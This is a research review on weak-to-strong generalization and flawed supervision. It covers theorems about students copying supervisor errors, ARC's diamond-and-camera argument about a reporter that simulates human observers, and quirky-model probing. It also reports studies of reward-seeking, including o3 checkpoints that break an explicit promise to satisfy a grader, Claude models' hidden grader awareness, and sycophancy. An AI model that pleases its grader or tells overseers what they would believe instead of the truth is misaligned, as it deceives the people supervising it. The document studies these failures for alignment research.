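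### When the student can fit the errors

The theorem guarantees nothing if the supervisor's function is itself one of the available readouts. The readout nearest to the supervisor is then the supervisor itself, so the disagreement is zero and the student copies every error. This is consistent with Burns and colleagues' probe experiment, in which the students could use all of their supervisors' activations and barely improved on their supervisors.

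The company's case shows that a small difference may separate a student that improves on the reviewers from one that copies their verdicts exactly. Of the company's 1,000 answers, 500 are correct. Suppose that 200 of the correct answers and 200 of the incorrect ones are long and confident. The reviewers approve any answer that is correct or is long and confident. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let l be 1 for a long, confident answer and 0 otherwise. If the student's readouts are weighted sums of c, l and a constant, the readout that best fits the verdicts is 0.2 + 0.6c + 0.5l.

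| Kind of answer | Number | Target | Reviewers' verdict | Student's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long and confident | 200 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Correct, other | 300 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Incorrect, long and confident | 200 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Incorrect, other | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The reviewers' squared error is 0.20, the student's is 0.14, and the disagreement between them is 0.06, exactly as the theorem allows. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the student accepts the same 700 answers as the reviewers, so it is no more accurate than they are. It ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, so a cut-off of 0.75 would give perfect decisions, but the company would need some true labels to find that cut-off.

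If the student has one more feature, equal to 1 only when an answer is correct as well as long and confident, the readout c + l minus this feature reproduces the verdicts perfectly. Every approved answer then scores exactly 1, so the useful ranking disappears and the richer representation has made the student worse. Large language models compute many features, so a readout that fits the reviewers' habits is likely to exist. Whether training finds it depends on the number of verdicts and the length of training.

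An exact account of the gain comes from Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. For squared error and students that fit linear readouts by least squares, they split the supervisor's error into a part that the student's readouts can represent and a part that they can't. The student inherits all of the former and none of the latter. If the target also has a part that the readouts can't represent, the student misses that too, so

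gain = unrepresentable part of the supervisor's error − unrepresentable part of the target

A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate a student trained on its labels will be. In one of Li and Cai's constructions, the supervisors all have an average squared error of 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 or 6, depending on whether it can represent the supervisor's largest errors.

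Li and Cai also prove that even with unlimited unlabelled data, it isn't always possible to tell whether the student has improved on the supervisor. One of their examples uses three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth 1 or −1. The supervisor outputs 2u + z + v, and the student, which can only use u and z, learns 2u + z. The disagreement between them is 1. If the target is ½u + v, the supervisor's squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25. If the target is −½u − v, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25. The student is therefore worse than the supervisor for the first target and better for the second, even though the inputs, labels, student and disagreement are the same in both cases. Charikar and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here because the target depends on v, which the student can't use. A company that wants to use disagreement to measure improvement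 must first know that its model can express the target, and it can't learn that from the supervisor's labels.

### Theories in which the representation changes

Keeping the representation fixed simplifies the mathematics but rules out the change in activations that Burns and colleagues saw when they probed fine-tuned models. Several newer theories let training change the representation, though only in very simple networks.

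*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) explains how a student can learn something its supervisor can't detect. Each input contains easy signals, hard signals or both. The supervisor is a linear network that learns the easy signals and does no better than guessing on inputs with only hard ones. But it labels inputs with both kinds correctly because it detects the easy signal, and a nonlinear student can learn the hard signal from those inputs. Similarly, a reviewer might reject a wrong answer because of an obvious false date, while the model learns from the same rejection to recognize the answer's faulty reasoning.

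The key assumption is that enough inputs contain both easy and hard signals. In Oh and colleagues' simulation, 40 per cent of inputs had only easy signals, 30 per cent had only hard ones and 30 per cent had both. About three quarters of the inputs with a hard signal therefore had the right label, which makes the supervisor's errors more like random errors than like the reviewers' consistent approval of long, confident, wrong answers. The supervisor was 85.1 per cent accurate. The student fitted every label and stayed near that accuracy when trained on 75 examples labelled by the supervisor, but exceeded it when trained on 2,000.

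With 20,000 examples, the student became almost perfect early in training, then got worse as it fit the wrong labels. This probably happened because the mislabelled examples dominate the network's updates once it fits the correctly labelled ones, as researchers found in image networks trained from scratch. Oh and colleagues prove that the early success happens, but they observed the later decline without proving it. They call the decline forgetting, although test accuracy can't show whether the hard signals disappeared from the network or only lost influence over its output. The pattern was weaker in a test on altered images of handwritten digits. The student's advantage over its supervisor was about 2 points with 1,000 or 1,500 examples and under 1 point with 2,000 or more, but results varied between runs by more than that.

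Unlike Oh and colleagues' student, which has no pretraining, the student in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) relies heavily on it. The reward is a sum of parts, one per task, and each part depends on a single direction in the space of inputs. Awano and Suzuki assume that pretraining has already narrowed each direction down to a small subspace, that the student's neurons are already grouped by task, and that nearly all training inputs come from the relevant subspace. The weak labels are then needed only to pick out a direction within that subspace. If the subspace has s dimensions, the number of labels the student needs grows as s^(3/2), however many dimensions the inputs have. For s = 100, that is about 1,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

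This theorem makes precise the idea that weak labels bring out what pretraining has already supplied. It is less reassuring about errors, because it requires a supervisor that is already close to the right direction and guarantees only that the student's error will be roughly as low as the supervisor's. The main benefits for Awano and Suzuki's student are that it learns efficiently and keeps its other abilities. They contrast this with ordinary fine-tuning on the task's true reward, which can overwrite features for similar tasks. But their version of ordinary fine-tuning also draws inputs from the whole space, so the advantage may come from the choice of inputs rather than from the weak labels.

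*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer theoretical account of where improvement stops. The target again depends on one direction, and pretraining starts the student near it because the pretraining data vary most along a similar direction. Near the target, a training step on weak labels moves the student closer on average as long as its distance from the target is more than φ/μ, where μ is the strength of the pull towards the target and φ is the most that the supervisor's bias can distort that pull. The student improves until it reaches about that distance, and further improvement isn't guaranteed. In this theoretical model, a student that starts from a random point learns almost nothing from a comparable number of examples, even with true labels.

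Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors, but later ones began to succeed after a fairly sharp transition. Success correlated with how well the model represented concepts as directions in its activations. Both improve as pretraining continues, so the correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other, but it fits the view that training on flawed labels uses an existing representation more than it creates a new one.

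### When the supervisor's bias remains

Other theorists reach a gloomier result by assuming a different kind of student. In Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, a base model is a mixture of "concepts", such as different personas, and the target is one of them. The supervisor uses the right concept but gets it somewhat wrong. Training fits the supervisor's labels while pulling the student back towards the base model with strength η. The student's expected squared error is then at least

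[B + η²P + η(1 − α)(1 − m)] / (1 + η)²

where B is the supervisor's squared bias, P is the base model's, α is the share of the target concept in the base model's mixture and m measures how well the supervisor's version of the concept matches the true one. With no pull, the student's error is at least the supervisor's full squared bias. With a very strong pull, it approaches the base model's. Values in between may reduce the error but can't remove it, and the number of labels doesn't appear in the formula.

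This does not contradict Charikar and colleagues, because the student here can fit any linear function of the input, including the supervisor's mistaken one, so nothing filters out the mistake. Somerstep and colleagues propose a remedy with the same geometry as the disagreement theorem. If the learner could replace the supervisor's labels with the nearest labels that are weighted averages of the base model's own concepts, most of the error would disappear.

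Nobody can list a language model's concepts, so in practice refinement approximates this step. The base model sees some examples labelled by the weaker supervisor in its prompt and answers each question afresh, and the new answers become the training data. In one test, a small model instructed to talk like a pirate wrongly said that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5, shown other examples of the small model's answers, kept the pirate style but correctly named Paul Newman.

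Refinement depends on the base model inferring the right concept from flawed examples. The mathematical version assumes that the supervisor's errors don't resemble any of the base model's other concepts. This holds for pirate dialect, where even a false claim is most easily explained as an attempt to talk like a pirate. The company's reviewers break this assumption because they approve long, confident, wrong answers along with correct ones. That looks a lot like judging which answers people find persuasive, and a language model could well have a concept of persuasiveness. It might then refine the reviewers' verdicts into more accurate judgments of persuasiveness.

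A follow-up paper, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), proves that refinement generally leaves an error of its own. In the paper's setting, the target and the base model differ only in how often they use each concept. If the base model misidentifies the concept behind the examples 10 per cent of the time, about 10 per cent of the refined answers come from the wrong concept, and collecting more answers doesn't lower that share. Training directly on the weak labels also leaves a permanent error. A third procedure converges on the target by estimating the mixture of concepts behind the weak labels and recombining them using the base model's versions. It needs information about the form of each concept that no one has for a real language model, so its main use is to show that the data contain more information than current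 methods extract.

### Weakly trained reward models on other data

All these theories assume that the student receives the same kind of input after training as during it. A reward model usually doesn't, because people ask new kinds of questions and the model it trains writes new kinds of answers. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained weakly supervised reward models on one set of comparisons and tested them on others, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A supervisor with one to two billion parameters learned from half of a dataset's original labels, then relabelled the other half for a student with eight billion parameters.

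When tested on the dataset they were trained on, the Llama students had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 32 to 146 per cent, depending on the dataset. Their supervisors were already within about two to five points of the ceiling, so a small change in accuracy makes a large difference to the PGR. This makes the apparent improvement over the 10 per cent that Burns and colleagues found less impressive. Plain training left the Qwen student less accurate than its supervisor on three of the six datasets. One Qwen ceiling was only 0.08 points above the supervisor, which makes that PGR close to meaningless.

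Le and colleagues trained Llama models on a dataset called HelpSteer3 and tested them on the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH. The plainly trained student fell further short of a strong model trained on the new dataset itself in this test than in any other. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each model or probe agreed with the recorded preference. All of them learned only from HelpSteer3.

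| Model or probe | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student, plain training | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Student, anchored | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Strong model, original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Probe on the plain student | 71.1 | 55.1 | 69.3 |
| Probe on the anchored student | 75.2 | 60.0 | 70.3 |

The plain student did well on HelpSteer3, the dataset it was trained on, but was barely better than chance on Anthropic Helpful. Weak labels weren't the main reason. A strong model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself scored 72.6 per cent there, 18.2 points above the student. A strong model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels still fell 11.7 points short, so only 6.6 points of the student's gap came from replacing those labels with weak ones. Averaged over all the datasets and both model families, the plain student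 fell 6.4 points short of a strong model trained on the new dataset, and weak labels accounted for 1.2 of those points. The plain student still beat its supervisor in 22 of the 24 transfers. Weak-to-strong gains therefore mostly persisted on new data, but they were small compared with the drop in performance from changing datasets.

The datasets differ in more than subject. HelpSteer3's preferred answers are about seven times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4 rather than people. Some of the loss may occur because the raters wanted different things. If so, a model would have to represent two targets to agree with both sets of labels.

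Le and colleagues suspected that training on weak labels moves the student's activations towards features that only help on the training dataset. They compared the activations with those of the starting model, using two standard measures of similarity, and found that they had drifted most in the middle and final layers. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and penalises the student for moving away from it. For a pair of answers a and b, the training penalty becomes

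L = L_weak + λ(D_a + D_b)

L_weak is the usual penalty for departing from the supervisor's preferences. D_a is the average squared difference between the student's final-layer activations and the frozen copy's over the words or word fragments in answer a. D_b is the same for answer b. The frozen copy is needed only during training, which takes about 14 per cent longer.

Anchoring raised the student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4 to 61.2 per cent, about the same as the strong model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels. Across all the datasets, it cut the average accuracy loss from weak labels on new data from 1.2 points to 0.2. Stopping training early, making smaller updates and penalising changes to the weights all helped less overall, although the weight-change penalty did better than anchoring on UltraFeedback. The students that drifted least weren't the best. The weakest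 of three values of λ, 0.0001, worked best, so the student benefits from changing its activations as long as it doesn't change them too much.

The probes in the table, which used HelpSteer3's original labels, are the most direct evidence of what the students represent. Anchoring raised probe accuracy by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3, 4.9 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 on UltraFeedback, so it preserved or created information about preferences that a linear probe can use. But there is little evidence that either student represents preferences more accurately than its output shows. The plain student's probe was less accurate than its output on HelpSteer3 and less than a point more accurate on the other two datasets, while the anchored student's probe was less accurate than its output on all three. Burns and colleagues, by contrast, found that the probe clearly beat the output. A reward model's score,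 like a linear probe's, is usually a weighted sum of activations, so a probe with enough correct labels should match it, and the probes' lower accuracy may reflect how the researchers fitted them. The comparison also lacks a probe on the starting model, which would show whether plain training had damaged the representation or only failed to improve it.

Anchoring also can't make up for what the starting model and the training data both lack. When Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3 were tested on Anthropic Helpful, the anchored student scored 56.8 per cent, below both the plain student and the supervisor at 59.4 per cent. The strong model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored only slightly higher than the anchored student, at 58.4 per cent.

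## Learning to predict the supervisor instead of the truth

A student trained on weak labels can beat its supervisor only by not copying some of the supervisor's errors. When the supervisor is a small model, the student may fail to copy them because a small model's mistakes are hard to predict. People's mistakes could be much easier to predict, since a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue that a model might learn to answer as people would even when it has already computed that they are wrong.

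### The diamond and the camera

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery and chooses its actions using a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People watch the predicted footage and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe, but some plans are too complicated for them to follow. If a plan let a thief put a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the footage would look fine.

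To predict that footage, the predictor must in some sense have inferred that the thief will put up the screen. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People's answers serve as its training labels. Training could produce either a direct translator, which finds whatever in those computations tracks the diamond and puts it into words, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person who saw the footage would answer.

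| Situation | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen in full view | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen behind a screen | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data include cases like the last row, the labels favour the human simulator. In the company's case, a direct translator would contradict 200 of the 1,000 verdicts, and a human simulator would contradict none. Even if the translator hedged by giving each of its answers a probability of 80 per cent, its average penalty would be about 0.5, while the simulator's would be close to zero. The simulator has this advantage only when the errors are systematic, because neither reporter can predict random ones.

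If the trainers leave out every case that people get wrong, the two reporters give the same answers on all the training data, so the labels don't favour either one. Christiano and colleagues treat this as the main difficulty and mostly assume error-free labels. They are fairly optimistic about errors as long as something else in training favours the direct translator. For example, if 10,000 labels are enough to teach it, they expect training to work with an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Human feedback is far less accurate than that, but they suggest ways to get closer. Trainers could penalise only answers that people are confident are wrong, have another AI system point out how the people might be mistaken, and recheck the few labels that most affect the reporter's answers in disputed cases.

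Better training data might rule out a reporter that simulates what human observers would believe. Someone could stage thefts designed to fool other people and label them truthfully, and a reporter that simulated the fooled observers would get these wrong. But a reporter that reasoned like an extremely careful person, checking for every trick a human could think of, would get them right and still miss a theft that relied on physics no human knows.

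Otherwise, the outcome depends on which reporter training finds more easily, and simplicity may favour the wrong one. The direct translator may start out simpler, because it only needs to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, whereas the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But that model stays the same size as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, and the translation may not. If the predictor represents the vault as a collection of atoms, the translator needs a long series of definitions to get from atoms to "diamond" and "pedestal". At some point the human simulator becomes simpler, and a penalty on complexity then favours it. A language model might reach that point sooner, because it already has a model of how people answer questions that a reporter could reuse. Christiano and colleagues discuss this shortcut, but their argument doesn't depend on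 it.

Atoms at least relate neatly to human concepts. Christiano and colleagues worry more about a predictor whose concepts don't, so that even someone who could inspect all its computations wouldn't know which of them represented "the diamond is in the vault". Such a mismatch seems less likely in the company example than in the vault example. Language models have learned from many examples of correct sums and working programs, so they probably share the human concepts of both.

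### Two attempts to favour the truth

A regulariser is an extra term in the training penalty that favours some kinds of solution over others. Christiano and colleagues consider one based on the order of the predictor's computations. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, but the human simulator needs the finished footage because its answer depends on what a person would see. Penalising the use of late stages of the computation should therefore favour the translator.

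The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the thief controls the camera, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the thief goes on to take it. A reporter can then save computation by answering "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps during training, the penalty favors it.

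The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. One, described in *ELK prize results*, would penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the situation barely changes. In an imagined series of thefts, the screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the footage. At that point a person can no longer see it happen, so the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator keeps answering "stolen". The proposal fails if the predictor represents the world in something like sentences. Inserting the word "not" is a small change to a sentence but can be a large change to the world it describes, so the direct translator's answers would change abruptly instead of the human simulator's.

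These counterexamples don't show that a real model would become a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe a single plausible case in which it fails, because they want a method that still works when AI systems are far more capable than people. Christiano put the chance that such a method is possible at perhaps 50 per cent. Experiments are needed to find out how often ordinary training produces something like a human simulator.

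### How much weak-to-strong students copied

In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran experiments with a small model in place of the human supervisor. After plain fine-tuning, students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right, a sign of shared errors. A student can still be more accurate than its supervisor while repeating most of its mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and its student gives the same answer on 95 per cent of those and on 70 per cent of the rest. The two then agree on 87.5 per cent of all questions, and the student is right on 75.5 per cent.

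The student may not have copied every error it shares with its supervisor, since a question that is hard for a small model can be hard for a large one too. Changes in the student's accuracy during training are better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen every training example once. It was presumably learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors, because it hadn't seen any example twice and so couldn't have memorised individual wrong labels through repetition. When the two models were close in size, accuracy usually kept rising.

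To measure how much the students lost by learning to predict the supervisor, Burns and colleagues checked them against true labels throughout training and picked the best stopping point. Compared with training to the end, stopping there raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. These gains may be slightly too high, because picking the best of several noisy measurements favours those that are high by chance. The company couldn't choose a stopping point this way without true labels. Stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest gained only about a third as much on the language tasks.

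The extra training term that rewards confident predictions reduced copying, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few settings, students trained with it matched the correct answers more often than they matched the supervisor's. On yes-or-no questions, this means they repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's errors.

Burns and colleagues also tested what happens when models learn only from easy cases with correct labels, the situation that produces the tie. Training on easy chess puzzles left performance on the hardest puzzles about the same or slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well. Easy puzzles may not teach the skills that hard ones require, so the chess result needn't involve anything like a human simulator. Still, it shows that correct labels on easy cases don't guarantee correct answers on hard ones.

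Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, even without early stopping. This goes against the simplest version of ARC's argument, because greater capacity should have made the errors easier to copy. The larger models may have represented the right answers more clearly, or they may have found a small model's mistakes hard to reproduce from limited data. A clearer representation of the right answers would help with any supervisor, including a person, but difficulty in reproducing mistakes would help with human feedback only if people's mistakes were also hard to reproduce.

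### Printing the supervisor's answer in the prompt

To find out what happens when imitation is easy, Burns and colleagues stated the weak label in every prompt. For example, if the small model had judged an answer correct, the prompt ended with "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match its supervisor by copying the label from the prompt.

| Training method | Average PGR, ordinary prompts | Average PGR, supervisor's answer in the prompt |
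|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence term | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

With plain fine-tuning, the students gained almost nothing over their supervisors. The confidence term still helped on several tasks, but its average (0.046 ± 0.108) can't be distinguished from zero. The students were as able to judge the questions as before, since their pretraining and the labels' accuracy hadn't changed, but copying the supervisor had become easier to learn than judging the questions. This supports the premise that, when a model can represent both the truth and the supervisor's answer, training on the supervisor's labels may connect its output to the supervisor's answer.

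The experiment is an extreme case, because in practice a reviewer's verdict doesn't appear beside the answer under review. It also measures only the students' outputs, so their activations may still have represented the right answers.

### From small models to people

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their set-up differs from people supervising a model more capable than themselves, both of which could make their results too optimistic. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human writing. The students in these experiments had no comparable pretraining on the output of small language models, so it is only mildly reassuring that the larger students copied their supervisors less. Even these students quickly learned the errors that Burns and colleagues placed on the longest prompts, which is the pattern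 closest to the company's case.

The other difference is that the models had probably seen similar questions and people's answers during pretraining. The image experiment with AlexNet as supervisor partly addresses this, because the students' pretraining included no category labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6 per cent of images, and two students trained on its labels reached 60.7 and 64.2 per cent, for a PGR of 58 and 42 per cent respectively. But these students were linear probes on fixed features, which limited how closely they could fit AlexNet's mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that weak labels can draw out knowledge the model never saw labelled, but not that a model free to learn the supervisor's habits would use that knowledge.

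### Do current models track their grader?

In reinforcement learning, the supervisor is often an automatic grader that scores a model's work. A model that tries to do what its developers want behaves the same as one that tries to please the grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. ARC's two reporters are hard to tell apart in the same way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

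Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents had to cover both the grader and the leadership, because a model told only about the grader might infer that users or developers want the same thing. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

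Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version evidently distinguished the grader's wishes from the leadership's and mostly followed the grader's. Later versions also generally followed the grader more on coding style, though the trend varied between tasks. These tests set one party's wishes against another's, whereas the company's conflict is between a fact and a verdict. The documents also spelled out the grader's preferences, which real training data rarely do.

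Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's evidence from the activations of two of its models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor on Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of awareness of a grader, even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes distinguished training tasks that were easier to cheat on from ones that were harder to cheat on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader in its activations, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This result meets the strictest of the three senses of "represent", since the model was using the information, but it doesn't show that the model also represented the right answer when the grader was wrong.

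Other researchers have looked for the model's own judgement. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports that models with 7 to 14 billion parameters can change their stated verdict while a judgement of correctness, entailment or safety stays readable in their activations. The change arises in late layers, after the judgement has become readable. Du and colleagues saw something similar in their small network, where the last layer replaced correct digits with memorised wrong ones. The larger models are general-purpose, however. Models that researchers deliberately train to err allow a more direct test, such as those in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023).

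*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studied reasoning models that had received a wrong suggestion from a user. Probes could use a model's activations to estimate the ratio between the probabilities of the suggested and correct answers. But estimating this ratio doesn't show whether the model represents the truth and the user's opinion separately or only the balance between them. For one model, classifiers that used only the text beat the probes by 8.7 per cent, so its activations may have added little information to the text.

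### Telling the model how reliable its supervisor is

If a model can represent its supervisor's standards separately from the truth, describing the supervisor might help it learn to tell them apart. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* with a 7-billion-parameter model that judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was correct. The training reward simulated a suggestible evaluator. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while approving it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, and each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, they told the model that its evaluator wasn't suggestible at all, a level it had never seen in training.

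The model's average rate of wrongly agreeing with the user fell to 21.6 per cent, compared with 47.9 per cent when it was trained without the descriptions and 47.6 per cent when they were randomly shuffled. However, three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree. The test was also easier than it sounds, because the reward already favoured the true answer whenever s was below 1. The model could therefore learn to be accurate for strict evaluators and then apply this to a stricter one. To use this method, the company would need to know which of its reviewers are fooled by long, confident answers, and to have some who aren't.

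### Recognising bad feedback from a verified record

A model that doesn't know how reliable its supervisor is might be able to work it out. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave language models a simple game in which one of two options pays a point and a source reports the result of each round. After four rounds the reports reverse. Either the winning option has changed or the source has begun to report the opposite of every result, and further reports can't show which. Everitt and colleagues had already proved that a learner can't resolve this kind of ambiguity without richer data or some assumption about how the reports go wrong. The same limit stops the company from detecting systematic errors with verdicts alone.

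Nik Khah then added one verified record showing the true result of a single round beside the source's report. A source that starts lying in this game keeps lying, so the record is enough to establish whether the source is lying. In some games the reports didn't reverse, so the models couldn't succeed by treating every reversal as a lie.

When the prompt included the record, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model identified a lying source at least 99 per cent of the time. They were much worse at identifying an honest one. Even when nothing had changed, the Qwen model called an honest source a liar 38 per cent of the time, and the Llama model did so 26 per cent of the time. When the winning option had changed, the rates were 58 and 48 per cent. Under a strict reading of the checks that Nik Khah fixed in advance, only the 38 per cent figure is fully reliable.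 In that condition, the Qwen model was always right when the prompt stated the answer outright, so it could read the task and its errors must have come from the inference.

False accusations matter because most feedback is right. If one source in ten were lying and a model caught every liar but also accused 38 per cent of honest sources, only about 23 per cent of the accused sources would be lying. A company that discarded feedback from accused sources would mostly throw away good labels. The errors also depended on irrelevant details. For the Qwen models, they depended mainly on which round the record covered, and for the Llama model, mainly on which letter stood for "honest".

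Nik Khah also asked, in a separate prompt, which of two new options paid. If a model knows that the source reports the opposite of every result, it should choose the option the source reported as losing. In at least 80 per cent of the games where the Qwen models had correctly identified a liar, they still chose the option the liar reported as winning. The Llama model chose correctly in 37 to 44 per cent of the games where it had identified a liar. These models are fairly old and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Newer models that can reason may do better at both judging the source and acting on that judgement.

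## Models trained to give systematically wrong answers

Researchers can test what a model represents on the questions its supervisor gets wrong by choosing the errors themselves. They train or prompt a model to make mistakes that follow a known rule, then try to read the right answer from its activations on questions where the rule gives a wrong answer.

### Wrong answers for Bob

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues trained models to give systematically wrong answers, using twelve sets of yes-or-no questions. Each set had correct labels and a second set of labels that followed a mistaken rule. The rule for capital cities was to pick the largest city in the region. The rule for pairs of sentences was to label them contradictory whenever the second sentence contained a word such as "not" or "never". The rule for sums was to accept an answer only if its first digit was one too high.

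The researchers fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training label was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice and followed the mistaken rule if it contained the name Bob.

They then fitted linear probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's output and the truth agree, and applied them to Bob's, where they differ. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. It ran each question twice, once with each possible answer attached, and gave the probe both sets of activations. In a harder test, the researchers fitted probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe trained on Bob's labels scored 0.53 on Bob's hard questions, and a probe trained on correct labels scored 0.87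 on Alice's. The best method reached 0.79, about 75 per cent of the way from 0.53 to 0.87.

Probes on the middle layers carried over best. On later layers, some probes followed the model's output and gave Bob's wrong answers, although those layers still represented the correct ones. When Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to fit a probe on Bob's prompts, it scored 0.862 at the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's prompts. Without those labels, the right direction was hard to find.

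They also tested an alarm that needs no examples of wrong answers. It records the scores of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flags any question with an unusual pattern of scores. With the best probes, it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. It did worse on the three question sets where the models had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests that it wasn't just detecting Bob's name, since that should have worked equally well on all the sets.

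### Correct labels in the same training

These results are weaker evidence about flawed feedback than they first appear. The training that taught each model Bob's mistakes also taught it the right answers for Alice, so computing the truth remained useful throughout training. Mallen and colleagues regard this as a strength, because it makes the models more like capable systems that represent the right answer internally. But the company's reviewers never correctly label long, confident, wrong answers, and the prompts contain no name that indicates when the reviewers' judgement fails.

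The type of error also matters, because reproducing some errors requires working out the correct answer. Bob's rule for addition does, since a model must compute the sum to check whether the first digit is one too high. His rule for sentence pairs only requires detecting a negative word. On the hard questions, the best probe recovered 81 per cent of the gap for addition and 86 per cent for sentence pairs. The models therefore still represented the target even where Bob's rule didn't require it, but Alice's labels could explain that. The reviewers' rule mixes the two types, since predicting their verdicts requires judging the correctness of short answers but not of long, confident ones.

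How heavily a model is fine-tuned may also matter. Most of the quirky models were fine-tuned by training only a small number of added weights. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the best probe recovered 69 per cent of the gap, down from 76 per cent.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) repeated the experiment with Mamba, a recurrent network, and a transformer of similar size. A recurrent network reads text in order and carries forward a compressed summary, while a transformer can look back at every earlier word. Ordinary linear probes fitted on Alice's easy questions had an average AUROC of 0.76 on Bob's hard questions for Mamba and 0.69 for the transformer, so the effect doesn't depend on one type of network.

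The scores behind these averages vary widely by task. Mamba hardly learned Bob's mistakes about capital cities, and its own output still scored 0.91 on his hard questions, compared with 0.83 for the probe. It did learn his mistakes about who wrote a book, and on those questions the output scored 0.21 and the probe 0.79. On addition, the output scored 0.31 and the probe 0.72. The model could partly square numbers, since its output scored 0.77 on Alice's hard questions, but the probe scored 0.50 on Bob's, no better than guessing.

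### False examples in the prompt

A model can also pick up errors from its prompt, without further training. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave eleven language models up to 40 examples of a classification task with the labels switched, so that every example of one class carried the label of another. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 switched examples than with correct ones. Its errors increasingly matched the switched labels, so it was imitating them rather than just getting confused.

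Halawi and colleagues applied the model's own output step to each layer's activations to see how its answer changed across layers, a method Du and colleagues later used. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and switched examples. On nearly every task, the two accuracies diverged sharply between layers 13 and 14 of GPT-J. Accuracy rose from there with correct examples and fell with switched ones.

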